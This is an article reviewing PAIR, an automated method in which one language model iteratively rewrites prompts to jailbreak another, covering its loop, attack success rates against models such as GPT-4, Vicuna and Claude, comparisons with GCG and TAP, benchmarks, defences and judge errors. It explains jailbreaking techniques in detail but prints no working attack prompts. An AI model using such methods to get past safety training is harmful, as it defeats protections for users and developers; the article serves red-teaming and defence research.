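# The reception and influence of PAIR, Patrick Chao's automated jailbreaking method

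## What PAIR is and what its authors reported

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, is an automated way of testing whether a large language model keeps to its safety training. One language model writes a prompt intended to make another produce something it should refuse. If the attempt fails, the first model rewrites the prompt based on the reply and tries again. Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2023 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. All six authors were at the University of Pennsylvania. They also presented the method at a workshop of that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and heavily revised the paper in July 2024.

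Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, usually so that its developer can fix the problems. Researchers call the model under test the target, and each harmful request in a test set a behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of behaviours (sometimes of test prompts) for which a judge declares a jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model.

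### Hand-written prompts and token searches

Much early red teaming relied on people to write the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks from them. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

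In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the tests. Their set-up already contained PAIR's three parts: one model generated questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Of half a million generated questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke more of them, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. The researchers were looking for any offensive reply, across as many kinds of question as possible, whereas a jailbreak attack is meant to make the target fulfil one particular request that it otherwise refuses.

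By mid-2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues had developed an automatic jailbreaking method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix to append to it. It starts with a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In each round, it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change of input would alter the output, to list promising token substitutions. It then tries 512 of them and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its response by complying. Running 500 rounds takes 256,000 evaluations for one behaviour, and the resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

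GCG is a white-box attack because it needs the model's internal parameters, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not release. A black-box attack needs only the model's answers. But suffixes computed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. Trying several such suffixes per behaviour, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 86.6% of behaviours with GPT-3.5 and 46.9% with GPT-4, but on only 2.1% with Claude 2. Sending the harmful request unaltered had worked 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% of the time, respectively.

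### The loop

Chao and colleagues wanted to automatically generate readable prompts like those human red teamers write, with far fewer queries than a token search needs. PAIR repeats four steps.

1. **Attack generation.** The attacker model receives standing instructions that describe its task and name the behaviour to elicit. It writes a candidate prompt, P.
2. **Target response.** The target model receives P and returns a response, R.
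3. **Scoring.** The judge examines P and R together and gives a score.
4. **Refinement.** If the judge has not declared a jailbreak, then P, R and the score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

Formally, PAIR searches for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target model's response to P and JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The method is black-box because this definition doesn't involve the target's gradients or parameters. PAIR's results depend heavily on JUDGE, which is another language model, because any response it classifies as a jailbreak counts as a success.

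The attacker receives every earlier prompt in the run, along with the target's reply and the score, while the target receives only the current prompt. Each prompt therefore has to work by itself rather than overcome the target's refusals over a long exchange, even though Chao and colleagues describe the process as a conversation between two models. A prompt that works can be sent unchanged to another model.

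Before each new prompt, the attacker also writes an "improvement", a few sentences on why the last attempt fell short and what to change. PAIR involves no training, so anything the attacker learns about the target is stored only in its conversation history and is lost when the run ends.

A single run of this kind is called a stream, and PAIR runs many in parallel. With N streams of at most K prompts each, the attack can send the target up to N times K prompts for one behaviour, a limit known as the query budget. The final paper uses 30 streams of depth 3, or 90 prompts. To keep the streams from all starting alike, Chao and colleagues divide them among three versions of the attacker's instructions, each with a different persuasive strategy. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes TAP, a later method, as a generalisation of PAIR that reduces to it when the search does not branch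 or prune.

### The results of July 2024

For the final paper, Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, as the attacker. They tested PAIR on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, a benchmark Chao also led.

| Target model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS, an academic group | 88% |
| Gemini Pro | Google | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 51% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 48% |
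| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 4% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Anthropic | 3% |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 0% |

These figures are for models that their makers have long since replaced. At the time, they compared well with GCG's, though not on every model. In the same paper, GCG reached 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2. On OpenAI's models, where GCG had to rely on suffixes computed on other models, it reached 4% on GPT-4 and 57% on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 result is higher than PAIR's by six behaviours in a hundred, too small a difference to rank the two methods on that model.

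PAIR and GCG differed much more in the time and memory they needed. Against Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds on average to find a jailbreak, used 366 megabytes of ordinary memory and cost $0.026 in fees. GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 gigabytes of memory on a specialised processor. But Vicuna was the easiest of the seven targets to jailbreak. Against a more resistant model, PAIR uses all 90 of its allotted prompts, which raises the fees.

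Chao and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR "struggles against strongly fine-tuned models", naming Llama 2 and the two Claude models. They suggest that such targets may need manual changes to the attacker's instructions or other settings. Those changes would bring back some of the human work that PAIR was meant to remove.

PAIR's success rate depends on the attacker model as well as the target. With Vicuna as the target, it was 88% when Mixtral wrote the prompts, 78% when another copy of Vicuna did, and 69% when GPT-3.5 did. Chao and colleagues, who count GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three, suspect that its safety training interfered and that it followed the required output format less reliably. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, later tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using attacks that mimic human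 red teamers. More capable models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Capability cannot fully explain PAIR's results, since the Llama 2 model on which it succeeded only 4% of the time was far smaller than Mixtral. Still, a low success rate for PAIR may result from a weak attacker as easily as from a robust target.

### How much the refinement adds

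The authors' test of breadth against depth casts doubt on whether iterative refinement, which PAIR is named for, is central to the method. They ran streams up to 12 prompts deep, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna, and found that jailbreaks were most likely at the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond a depth of 50, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They therefore settled on 30 shallow streams.

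The attacker writes its first prompt before receiving any reply, so a success on the first query cannot come from refinement. In the final configuration, 30 of the 90 prompts are first drafts, and the rest have been rewritten only once or twice. This suggests that much of PAIR's strength comes from sampling many varied openings.

Falling returns do not show whether refinement helps, though. If refinement did nothing and every query had an independent 40% chance of success, the first query would break 40% of behaviours, the second 24% and the third about 14%, because fewer would remain each time. The remaining behaviours also tend to be harder, so returns could fall even if refinement helped a good deal. Comparing refined queries with the same number of fresh starts would distinguish the two explanations.

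*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a comparison close to this for a similar attacker loop that had to get past a monitor as well as the target model. Ten adaptive turns did worse than ten independent repeats of the first turn. However, the paper calculated the figure for the repeats from the share p of attacks that succeeded on the first turn, using 1 − (1 − p)^T as the probability of success in T repeats. This formula overestimates the success of repetition whenever some starting points are harder than others. If half of them succeeded 40% of the time and the other half never did, the first-turn rate would be 20% and the formula would predict 89% after ten repeats, when the true figure could not exceed 50%. The result is therefore weaker evidence against deep refinement than it first appears.

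Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions, again with Mixtral attacking Vicuna. Success fell from 93% to 87% without the written "improvement", and to 76% without the worked examples of adversarial prompts. The first drop is hard to tell from noise, because the main results give 88% for what appears to be the same configuration. The second is larger, and the examples are included from the first query, before any refinement begins.

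*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), which proposes a competing method, extended PAIR to 15 iterations against Llama 2 and gained only two successes after the third, or 11% of the total. The paper's explanation is that, after a few refusals, the attacker tended to drift towards prompts that the target would accept because they no longer made the same request. The competing method, which steers by a numerical loss computed from the target, made 37% of its jailbreaks after the third iteration. Long searches can therefore help when the feedback is rich enough, but a flat refusal gives the attacker little information about what to try next.

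*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on Claude Opus 4.8, where PAIR's successes were somewhat more spread out but still fell mostly in the first two iterations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran PAIR with a single stream, to exclude repeated sampling, and varied the attacker's template. At depth 3 on the small open model Mistral-7B, all the templates together succeeded on 19 percentage points more of the test prompts than the best single template. Different templates succeed on different behaviours, which is a reason to prefer breadth, although using every template also requires more queries.

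*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In one experiment, a model wrote batches of 100 attack prompts. The prompts did not work as written, so the researchers turned to PAIR to refine them. Drafting alone was not enough in this case, though the researchers were making a practical fix and not running a controlled comparison. Overall, the most plausible reading is that one or two rewrites help, and that after those it is usually better to use the next query on a new prompt.

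### Why it was easy to adopt

PAIR needs only query access to the target, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. It involves no training, and it needs no GPU if the attacker model is also hosted by someone else. Chao and colleagues published their code. The attacker, target and judge are separate components, so a researcher can replace any of them without changing the others.

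PAIR's prompts are also ordinary prose, so a developer can read a successful one and see roughly what went wrong. This also makes them harder to filter. Chao and colleagues tested a defence that blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The filter worked better against PAIR on GPT-3.5, where it cut the success rate from 51% to 17%.

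PAIR's modest requirements still matter three years on. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used an implementation of PAIR from HarmBench, a benchmark of red-teaming methods, with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model small enough to run on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. The researchers chose PAIR as a method of middling strength because simpler attacks had failed on their targets and they considered elaborate systems of several cooperating models stronger.

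## PAIR as a standard comparison and a starting point for later methods

Researchers compare new attacks and defences with an established attack, called a baseline, and they have used PAIR as one for three purposes. Some try to beat it with a new attack, as Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues did in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which introduced TAP. Some run it against a protected model to test the protection, as the HarmBench team did with its own defence. Others use it to study other questions, as Panfilov and colleagues did when they measured how an attacker's general ability affects its success.

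An attack can be a standard baseline without being a strong one. It becomes standard when its code is public and many groups have run it, so that new results can be compared with old ones. It is strong if it comes close to the best an attacker could do. Confusing the two is most dangerous when testing a defence, because a model can withstand a well-known but mediocre attack and still fall to a better one.

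### HarmBench

In early 2024 it was hard to tell how strong PAIR was, because nearly every group tested its attack in its own way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers. They built a common test of 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are self-contained "standard" requests, 100 come with background text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. For each behaviour, an attack generates test prompts, the target model generates a fixed 512 tokens in response, and a classifier determines whether the response attempts the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues used this procedure to test 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences.

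The table gives average success rates over all the text behaviours. GCG cannot run on closed models, so its average covers only 19 open ones, while the other averages also include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last column corrects for this by averaging HarmBench's figures for each attack over the same 19 models.

| Attack | Published average | Average over GCG's 19 models |
|---|---|---|
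| GCG | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| TAP | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| PAIR | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Direct request | about 25% | about 29% |

On the models where both attacks could run, GCG's lead over PAIR shrinks from almost 14 percentage points to fewer than nine, though PAIR is still a middling attack by this measure. PAIR averaged only about 26% on the eight closed models, which lowered its overall figure but not GCG's.

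PAIR's average is about 15 points above that of the direct request, but the gain varied enormously between models. These are the results for six of them on the 200 standard behaviours:

| Target model | Direct request | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 7.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 10.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 35.0% | 41.0% |
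| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 70.0% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106, PAIR's rewriting gained only six percentage points over asking directly, or 12 behaviours out of 200. On Zephyr, PAIR did worse than asking directly. Zephyr's developers had tuned it to be helpful and had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, so it had little resistance to overcome. A likely reason PAIR did worse is that its rewritten requests drifted, as they did against Llama 2, towards something milder than the behaviour requires.

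A PAIR success rate therefore means little without the direct-request rate beside it. Zephyr is certainly less safe than GPT-4 Turbo, but PAIR contributed nothing to Zephyr's failures, so the last column alone could mislead a reader into thinking that PAIR works better on Zephyr.

### A defence trained against one attack

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to test their own defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training to teach it to resist. The team kept a pool of 180 GCG prompts and repeatedly updated samples of them against the current version of the model. For each sampled prompt, they trained the model to be less likely to give the compliant opening that GCG aims for and more likely to give a fixed refusal. They replaced part of the pool from time to time to keep the prompts varied.

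Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it has the same base model and a similar training procedure but lacks R2D2. Across all the text behaviours, GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr and 5.5% on the R2D2 model. PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. On the standard behaviours alone, the R2D2 model complied with 1.0% of direct requests and GCG never succeeded, but PAIR succeeded 57.5% of the time and TAP 76.5%.

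The model had learned to refuse blunt requests and requests with strange suffixes, but not requests for the same behaviours that another model had reworded in fluent prose. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several dissimilar attacks for the resistance to generalise.

The R2D2 model nevertheless had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models in the comparison, partly because of which attacks were included. Seven of the 16 text methods search for strings of tokens, as GCG does, and none of them exceeded 5.5% on this model. Averaging over attacks favours defences that resist the largest family of attacks. PAIR was useful here because it differed from the attack used in training, even though it was weaker than GCG on most open models.

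### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench* (2024), by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, sorts its 100 harmful behaviours into ten categories and adds 100 harmless requests on matching themes to reveal models that refuse too much. It is smaller than HarmBench and puts more weight on reproducibility. The benchmark fixes the scoring procedure and includes the jailbreak prompts and the targets' responses, so that others can check a claimed success rate.

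JailbreakBench included PAIR's prompts from the start, so groups that adopted the benchmark could compare their results with PAIR's and reuse its prompts without running the attack. The final PAIR paper used the benchmark's behaviours, which meant that the same researchers had created both the attack and one of its main tests. However, the benchmark also included competing attacks, and because it is open, others can easily check it for favouritism.

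Reusing stored prompts takes less compute than running PAIR, but it is a weaker test because the attacker wrote each prompt in response to a particular target. In a fresh run, the attacker would adapt its prompts to the newly defended model's refusals. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that, when filters and other protections are placed around a model, it is hard to tell a robust system from an inadequately tested one without attacks adapted to the specific defence.

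### TAP and other successors

TAP keeps PAIR's attacker, target and judge but changes how the search spreads. In PAIR, each prompt has one successor, so a stream with a poor opening has to work from it until the stream ends. TAP proceeds in rounds:

1. The attacker writes several different revisions of each prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards revisions that have drifted away from the original request, before they reach the target.
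3. The target answers the remaining prompts and the judge scores the answers.
4. Only the highest-scoring prompts go forward to the next round.

Branching and pruning, which PAIR lacks, address two of its problems. PAIR cannot abandon a bad line of attack for a better one, and it wastes queries on prompts that no longer ask for the harmful behaviour.

Mehrotra and colleagues reported that TAP jailbroke GPT-4 for 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP reached 84% with 22.5 queries, while PAIR reached 44% with 47.1. These counts include only prompts sent to the target. TAP also has to write and evaluate the prompts it discards, so it reduces total computation by less than it reduces queries.

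HarmBench found a much smaller advantage for TAP over PAIR, 4.5 points on average. One possible reason is that Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models inside both attacks with Mixtral, and TAP relies on its evaluator to decide which lines of attack to keep. They also ran a version of TAP with GPT-4 as both judge and target, then replayed the resulting prompts on other models. On GPT-4 Turbo, the replayed prompts succeeded for 58.5% of behaviours, compared with 36.4% when TAP attacked that model directly using Mixtral. The two versions differ in both judge and target, so this comparison does not isolate the judge's effect, but the choice of models mattered more than the difference between TAP and PAIR.

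Some researchers have treated PAIR and TAP as nearly interchangeable. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues compared their attack with PAIR but not TAP, partly because the two methods were so similar.

Other methods driven by language models depart further from PAIR's design. PAP has an attacker reword a request using a list of persuasion techniques, with no feedback from the target. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation in which earlier turns stay in the target's context, and the attacker withdraws any turn that the target refuses. AutoDAN-Turbo, unlike PAIR, builds a library of strategies that it can apply to later requests. AutoRedTeamer (2025) likewise records which attacks have worked, and adds an agent that looks for new ones in published research.

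### One name, several set-ups

PAIR's parts are replaceable, so the name covers different set-ups. Chao and colleagues reported 88% success on Vicuna 13B, while HarmBench reported 59.0% for standard behaviours. The two tests used different behaviours and judges, and possibly different releases of Vicuna. HarmBench also switched to Mixtral to save money, and acknowledged that this may have weakened the attack. Both figures are valid, but a paper that claims to beat PAIR by 20 points may have beaten only one version of it.

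Panfilov and colleagues used another version of PAIR, with five streams of five rounds. They fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their safety training, so that none would refuse to act as an attacker, and used them to attack 29 targets. The attacker model also served as the judge during each run. HarmBench's classifier then checked all 25 answers, and a behaviour counted as jailbroken if at least one answer succeeded. They used 50 HarmBench behaviours and also ran TAP, PAP and Crescendo, though not on every pairing of attacker and target.

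They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If an attacker scores a and a target scores t, the capability gap is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

They then fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate. Taking the best attack for each pairing, the median line across most targets was

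logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When attacker and target are equally capable, this gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, a gap of about −1, the rate drops to 7%, while a gap of +1 raises it to 72%. Small differences in capability can therefore matter more than the choice between two similar attacks.

Safety training can make a model's MMLU-Pro score a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. The three Llama 2 models and the smallest of the original Llama 3 models resisted far better than their scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the median line. They suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which in Llama 2's case also made the models refuse some harmless requests. HarmBench had already found that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones of the same family, which suggested that training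 matters more than scale.

The study also measured the judge's effect separately from the attacker's. When each of two attackers ran PAIR with different judges, the choice of judge made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 prompts succeeded. A better judge did help when only the top-ranked prompt counted, because it ranked the attempts more accurately. Published PAIR results may therefore differ partly because some studies score every prompt and others score only the one the attack selects, which lowers the measured success rate when the judge is weak.

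TAP did best overall in this comparison, which shares an author with the original TAP paper. With similar query budgets, PAIR and TAP generally outperformed PAP and Crescendo, although the latter two did better on some of the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. If a new method uses a better attacker model than the PAIR baseline, some of its apparent improvement comes from the model.

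### PAIR in 2026

PAIR is still used for all three purposes. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for an attacker trained to extract hidden instructions from systems of cooperating models. PAIR succeeded at this task in only 3% to 11% of attempts.

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used PAIR to stress-test SafeRemind, a defence for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. SafeRemind inserts a safety reminder into the thinking when the model is highly certain about its next word, on the theory that the model is then committing to a course. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 91% of the answers that DeepSeek-R1 7B gave to PAIR's prompts with SafeRemind as safe.

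SafeRemind's high score under PAIR is weak evidence that it can resist a determined attacker, because the undefended model also scored as safer under PAIR than without an attack. The classifier rated 53% of the undefended model's answers to JailbreakBench's direct requests as safe, compared with 68% of its answers to PAIR's prompts. The share of answers containing typical refusal phrases fell from 52% to 13%. PAIR apparently made the model refuse less often, but many of the answers it then gave were harmless, or at least the classifier rated them so. The pattern resembles HarmBench's result for Zephyr. Of the four attacks that Kim and colleagues tried, only AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, lowered the undefended model's safety score.

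*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses PAIR to examine how refusal works inside a model. A language model's layers alternate between attention components, which combine information from different parts of the text, and feed-forward components, or MLPs. The researchers found that attention carried the clearer signal that a request was harmful, while the MLPs did more to push the model towards refusing. They turned these findings into two scores, one for recognising harm and one for moving towards refusal, and compared prompts from several attacks on three models.

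PAIR's prompts left much of the model's harm-recognition signal in place but produced only a weak push towards refusal. Prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that wraps a harmful request inside another task, weakened recognition much more. GCG's prompts produced nearly as strong a push towards refusal as plain harmful requests, and succeeded less often. These averages over groups of prompts do not prove that the weak push caused the jailbreaks, but they suggest that a model can fail against PAIR while still detecting harm, so training it only to recognise harm better might not be enough.

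All three papers ran PAIR on open models, mostly small ones, rather than on leading commercial systems. The red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception. The capability results give a more general reason for caution about recent scores. Mixtral, the attacker in Chao's final paper, scored 40% on MMLU-Pro in the version that Panfilov and colleagues used. For an attacker with that score, their median line predicts a success rate of about 1% against a target that scores 85%. PAIR with its 2024 attacker is therefore likely to fail almost every time against a much more capable model, even if that model would be vulnerable to PAIR with an up-to-date attacker.

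## How success was judged and counted

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as on the attack and the target. Three evaluations, two by Chao and colleagues and one by Mazeika and colleagues, produced very different figures for the same pairings:

| Attack and target | PAIR paper, October 2023 | PAIR paper, July 2024 | HarmBench, standard behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna 13B | 100% | 88% | 59% |
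| GCG on Llama 2 7B | 54% | 2% | 34.5% |

Chao and colleagues changed nearly every part of the experiment between the two versions of their paper. The 2023 version used 50 behaviours from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published with GCG, while the 2024 version used JailbreakBench's 100. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Mixtral replaced Vicuna as the attacker, and the query budget rose from 60 to 90. Some targets changed too, with Google's Gemini Pro replacing its PaLM 2. An appendix to the final paper reprints the 2023 results with PaLM 2's figures in a column headed "Gemini", so readers can mistake them for results on the newer model. HarmBench used its own behaviours and judge, and let each target write 512 tokens, compared with 150 in the 2023 paper.

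The judge is an obvious possible cause of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it. With Vicuna writing the prompts, PAIR's score on Vicuna fell by 22 points between versions, to 78% in the 2024 set-up, despite the larger budget. Switching the attacker to Mixtral raised the score.

GCG's drop from 54% to 2% is even harder to attribute to Llama Guard. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran GCG against Llama 2 on the same 100 behaviours with a judge that missed very few jailbreaks, and measured only 3%. They suggest that their behaviours are harder than earlier ones, but they also found fairly consistent success rates across the sources of those behaviours, including AdvBench, which counts against that explanation. Details such as the system prompt and the way the software splits text into tokens may have contributed, since they warn that both can make results highly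 variable.

Changing the number of tokens a target generates can also shift the success rate, by up to 30% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests when the judge simply searched for certain phrases. They considered comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had not standardised this number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a shift probably means the judge is making mistakes, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Fixing the length makes studies easier to compare but leaves those mistakes in place.

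### Six judges

For the final paper, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 responses that people had labelled. Two were general models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The other four were GCG's original rule, which checks for stock refusal phrases, and three classifiers: Llama Guard, one built on the older language model BERT, and one from a 2023 red-teaming competition.

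GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 88% of the responses, with a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 7%. Llama Guard agreed on 76%, with a false positive rate of 7% and a false negative rate of 47%. These figures imply that about 43 of the 100 responses were real jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed about 20 of them and GPT-4 about three, but Llama Guard wrongly counted only about four harmless responses as jailbreaks, compared with about nine for GPT-4.

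Chao and colleagues nevertheless chose Llama Guard. They wanted a cautious judge that would rarely count a failed jailbreak as a success. They also wanted an open model that other researchers could run unchanged, whereas OpenAI can alter or withdraw GPT-4. The BERT classifier had even fewer false positives, so they did not choose on caution alone.

A judge that misses many jailbreaks gives a conservative estimate of an attack's success rate, but a developer who uses the same judge to test a model or defence will overstate its safety.

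The HarmBench and JailbreakBench tests also favoured GPT-4 with the PAIR paper's judging instructions:

| Test | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR paper, 100 responses | 88% | 76% |
| HarmBench, agreement with human labels | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench, robustness test | 89.6% | 74.2% |
| JailbreakBench, 300 responses | 90.3% | 72.0% |

The robustness test used responses that refuse at first and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful text about some other behaviour. Llama Guard caught about half of the responses that began with a refusal, while GPT-4 caught 89%. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 21% of the texts about another behaviour, and Llama Guard 27%. Such errors matter for PAIR because its prompts sometimes drift from the original request. In the PAIR paper's set-up, Llama Guard is given the prompt and response but no separate statement of the behaviour. It checks for unsafe content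 in seven broad categories, so it can accept an answer to a different harmful question.

No judge performed best in every test. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time in HarmBench's test but only 78% in JailbreakBench's, where it flagged many harmless answers to innocent questions that resembled harmful ones. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses is therefore a rough guide to its accuracy on another.

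### From judge errors to success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let a be the true attack success rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The success rate that the judge will report, on average, is

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

An attack's measured success rate includes both the real jailbreaks that the judge catches and the harmless responses that it mistakes for jailbreaks. Suppose that an attack truly succeeds half the time. In the PAIR paper's test, GPT-4 caught 93% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless responses, so the measured rate would be 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or about 54.5%. With Llama Guard, which had rates of 53% and 7%, it would be 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.5, or 30%, more than 24 points lower for the same attack.

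The formula assumes that the judge scores one response per behaviour and is equally error-prone on every response. PAIR breaks the first assumption because it continues when the judge misses a jailbreak, and often produces another. Llama Guard has a true positive rate of 53%, so on single responses it could report a success rate of at most 53%, even if every response were a jailbreak. For PAIR on Vicuna, it reported 88%. If its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of three real jailbreaks about 90% of the time.

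Repeated attempts also make a false positive more likely. If Llama Guard independently misjudged 7% of harmless responses, a set of 90 would almost certainly include at least one false success. In practice the errors are not independent, and plain refusals seem to cause very few, since PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2.1 with the same judge and budget. The risk is greater when the target gives long, half-compliant answers.

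This may explain an odd pattern in comparisons of PAIR and GCG on Vicuna 13B:

| Evaluation | Judge | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR paper, October 2023 | GPT-4 | 100% | 98% |
| PAIR paper, July 2024 | Llama Guard | 88% | 56% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | 69% | 80% |
| HarmBench, standard behaviours | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 59% | 87% |

PAIR clearly beat GCG only when Llama Guard was the judge. JailbreakBench used the same 100 behaviours, and the same attacker and budget for PAIR, but GCG scored higher. GCG normally produces one suffix per behaviour, so it has no further attempt if the judge misses a jailbreak. If its true success rate was the 80% that JailbreakBench measured, the formula predicts a score of about 44% with Llama Guard. The reported score was 56%, which is higher than predicted but still well below 80%. Llama Guard's many false negatives probably lowered GCG's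 score more than PAIR's, although differences between runs may also have contributed.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how the same problem can distort comparisons between models, though they did not test PAIR. In one example, two models are equally vulnerable and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model. They recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack. The PAIR paper's test gives a single pair of error rates for each judge, so it cannot show whether Llama Guard is worse at spotting jailbreaks of Llama 2 than of Vicuna.

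### Steering and grading with the same judge

PAIR uses the same judge to guide its attacks and to score them for the published results. Mazeika and colleagues criticise both PAIR and TAP for this, because an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses. PAIR does not train its attacker on the judge's scores, which limits the danger, but it stops at the first response the judge accepts, and no later step corrects a false positive.

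To keep attacks from learning to fool the test classifier that grades them, HarmBench provides a separate validation classifier for them to consult while they run. The team built the two from different base models and gave the validation classifier only half of the training examples. The test classifier still made 26 of the validation classifier's 51 errors on human-labelled responses, so an attack that learned to fool one would sometimes fool the other.

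JailbreakBench likewise forbids submitted attacks from using its official judge, Llama 3 70B. With this outside judge, PAIR's score on Vicuna was 19 points lower than in the PAIR paper, as one would expect if self-grading had inflated the earlier result. The score also fell on GPT-4, from 48% to 34%, but rose on GPT-3.5, from 51% to 71%. Inflation cannot explain the rise, but jailbreaks that Llama Guard missed might, as might a different release of GPT-3.5.

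Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of steering judge hardly mattered once a separate classifier graded every attempt. This is reassuring, because most of the problem then seems to lie in the final grading, which researchers can fix without rerunning the attack by passing PAIR's saved responses to another judge.

### One success in ninety attempts

PAIR counts a behaviour as jailbroken if any of up to 90 prompts succeeds, whereas a direct request usually gets one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these measure different things, and that anyone can raise a success rate by allowing more tries. In their main example, another attack, by Huang and colleagues, scored 89% with 392 responses per request, while GCG scored 31% with one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

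They then tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. They used a high temperature of 2.0, which made the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

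The result does not mean that 50 direct requests would match PAIR. Chouldechova and colleagues say that many of the 160 requests are not really harmful. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity. Llama 2 refused every direct request for HarmBench's standard behaviours when each was tried once, so those behaviours would be a much harder test of repeated asking.

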